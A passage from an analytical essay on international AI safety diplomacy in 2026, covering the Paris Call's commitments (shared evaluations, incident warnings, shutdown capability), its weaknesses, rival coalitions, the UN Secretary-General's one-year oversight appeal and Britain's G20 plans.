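The signatories promise to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models and to publish the results that aren't sensitive. They also want to warn each other about serious incidents and give whistleblowers safe channels. Developers commit to being able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. This goes further than the British agreement in *AI 2027*, which covers only released models. But the developers don't say when they would shut a model down, and they promise to support outside evaluation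 only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The declaration contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. The list of urgent tasks also varies between versions. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include verification, but the Canadian text does not. A coalition that wanted to broker a deal between the two powers would need verification more than anything else on the list.

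The Paris Call is closest to the eight-country plan in its membership, but its members haven't threatened to withhold anything. This probably helped them get American companies to sign, but it also means Google and Meta lose nothing by staying out. Governments could change this without confronting Washington if they bought AI only from companies that had signed and met the promises by a fixed date.

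Other countries besides France were trying to organise such a group. On 21 September leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human control of the most advanced AI. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France hadn't signed. Seven weeks later Macron hosted a declaration of his own, which refers to the September call. European governments seem to agree that someone should bring countries together, but they haven't yet agreed on who should do it.

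For now, countries can partner with the United States and also support limits on AI. A week after the Paris meeting, *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) reported new cooperation that included two of the Paris signatories. They did not have to choose between the two because the Paris Call requires so little of them. A demand for binding inspections, or for a pause that Washington opposed, would make it much harder to do both.

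On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Unlike the Paris Call, his appeal sets a deadline. He also addressed it to both superpowers, but he can't make them agree, and either could veto a binding resolution in the Security Council.

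A year would be very fast for a treaty. Scott and Pan recall that 59 states signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 under American leadership. Ireland, a small neutral country, had raised the idea at the UN ten years earlier. Ireland's role is an encouraging precedent for a European broker, though the treaty succeeded only once Washington and Moscow both wanted it.

Britain is planning the next attempt for 2027, when it wants to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States and China are both members, so Britain could present the same text to both. It would be asking China to accept standards that the United States, Britain's closest ally, has so far declined to sign.
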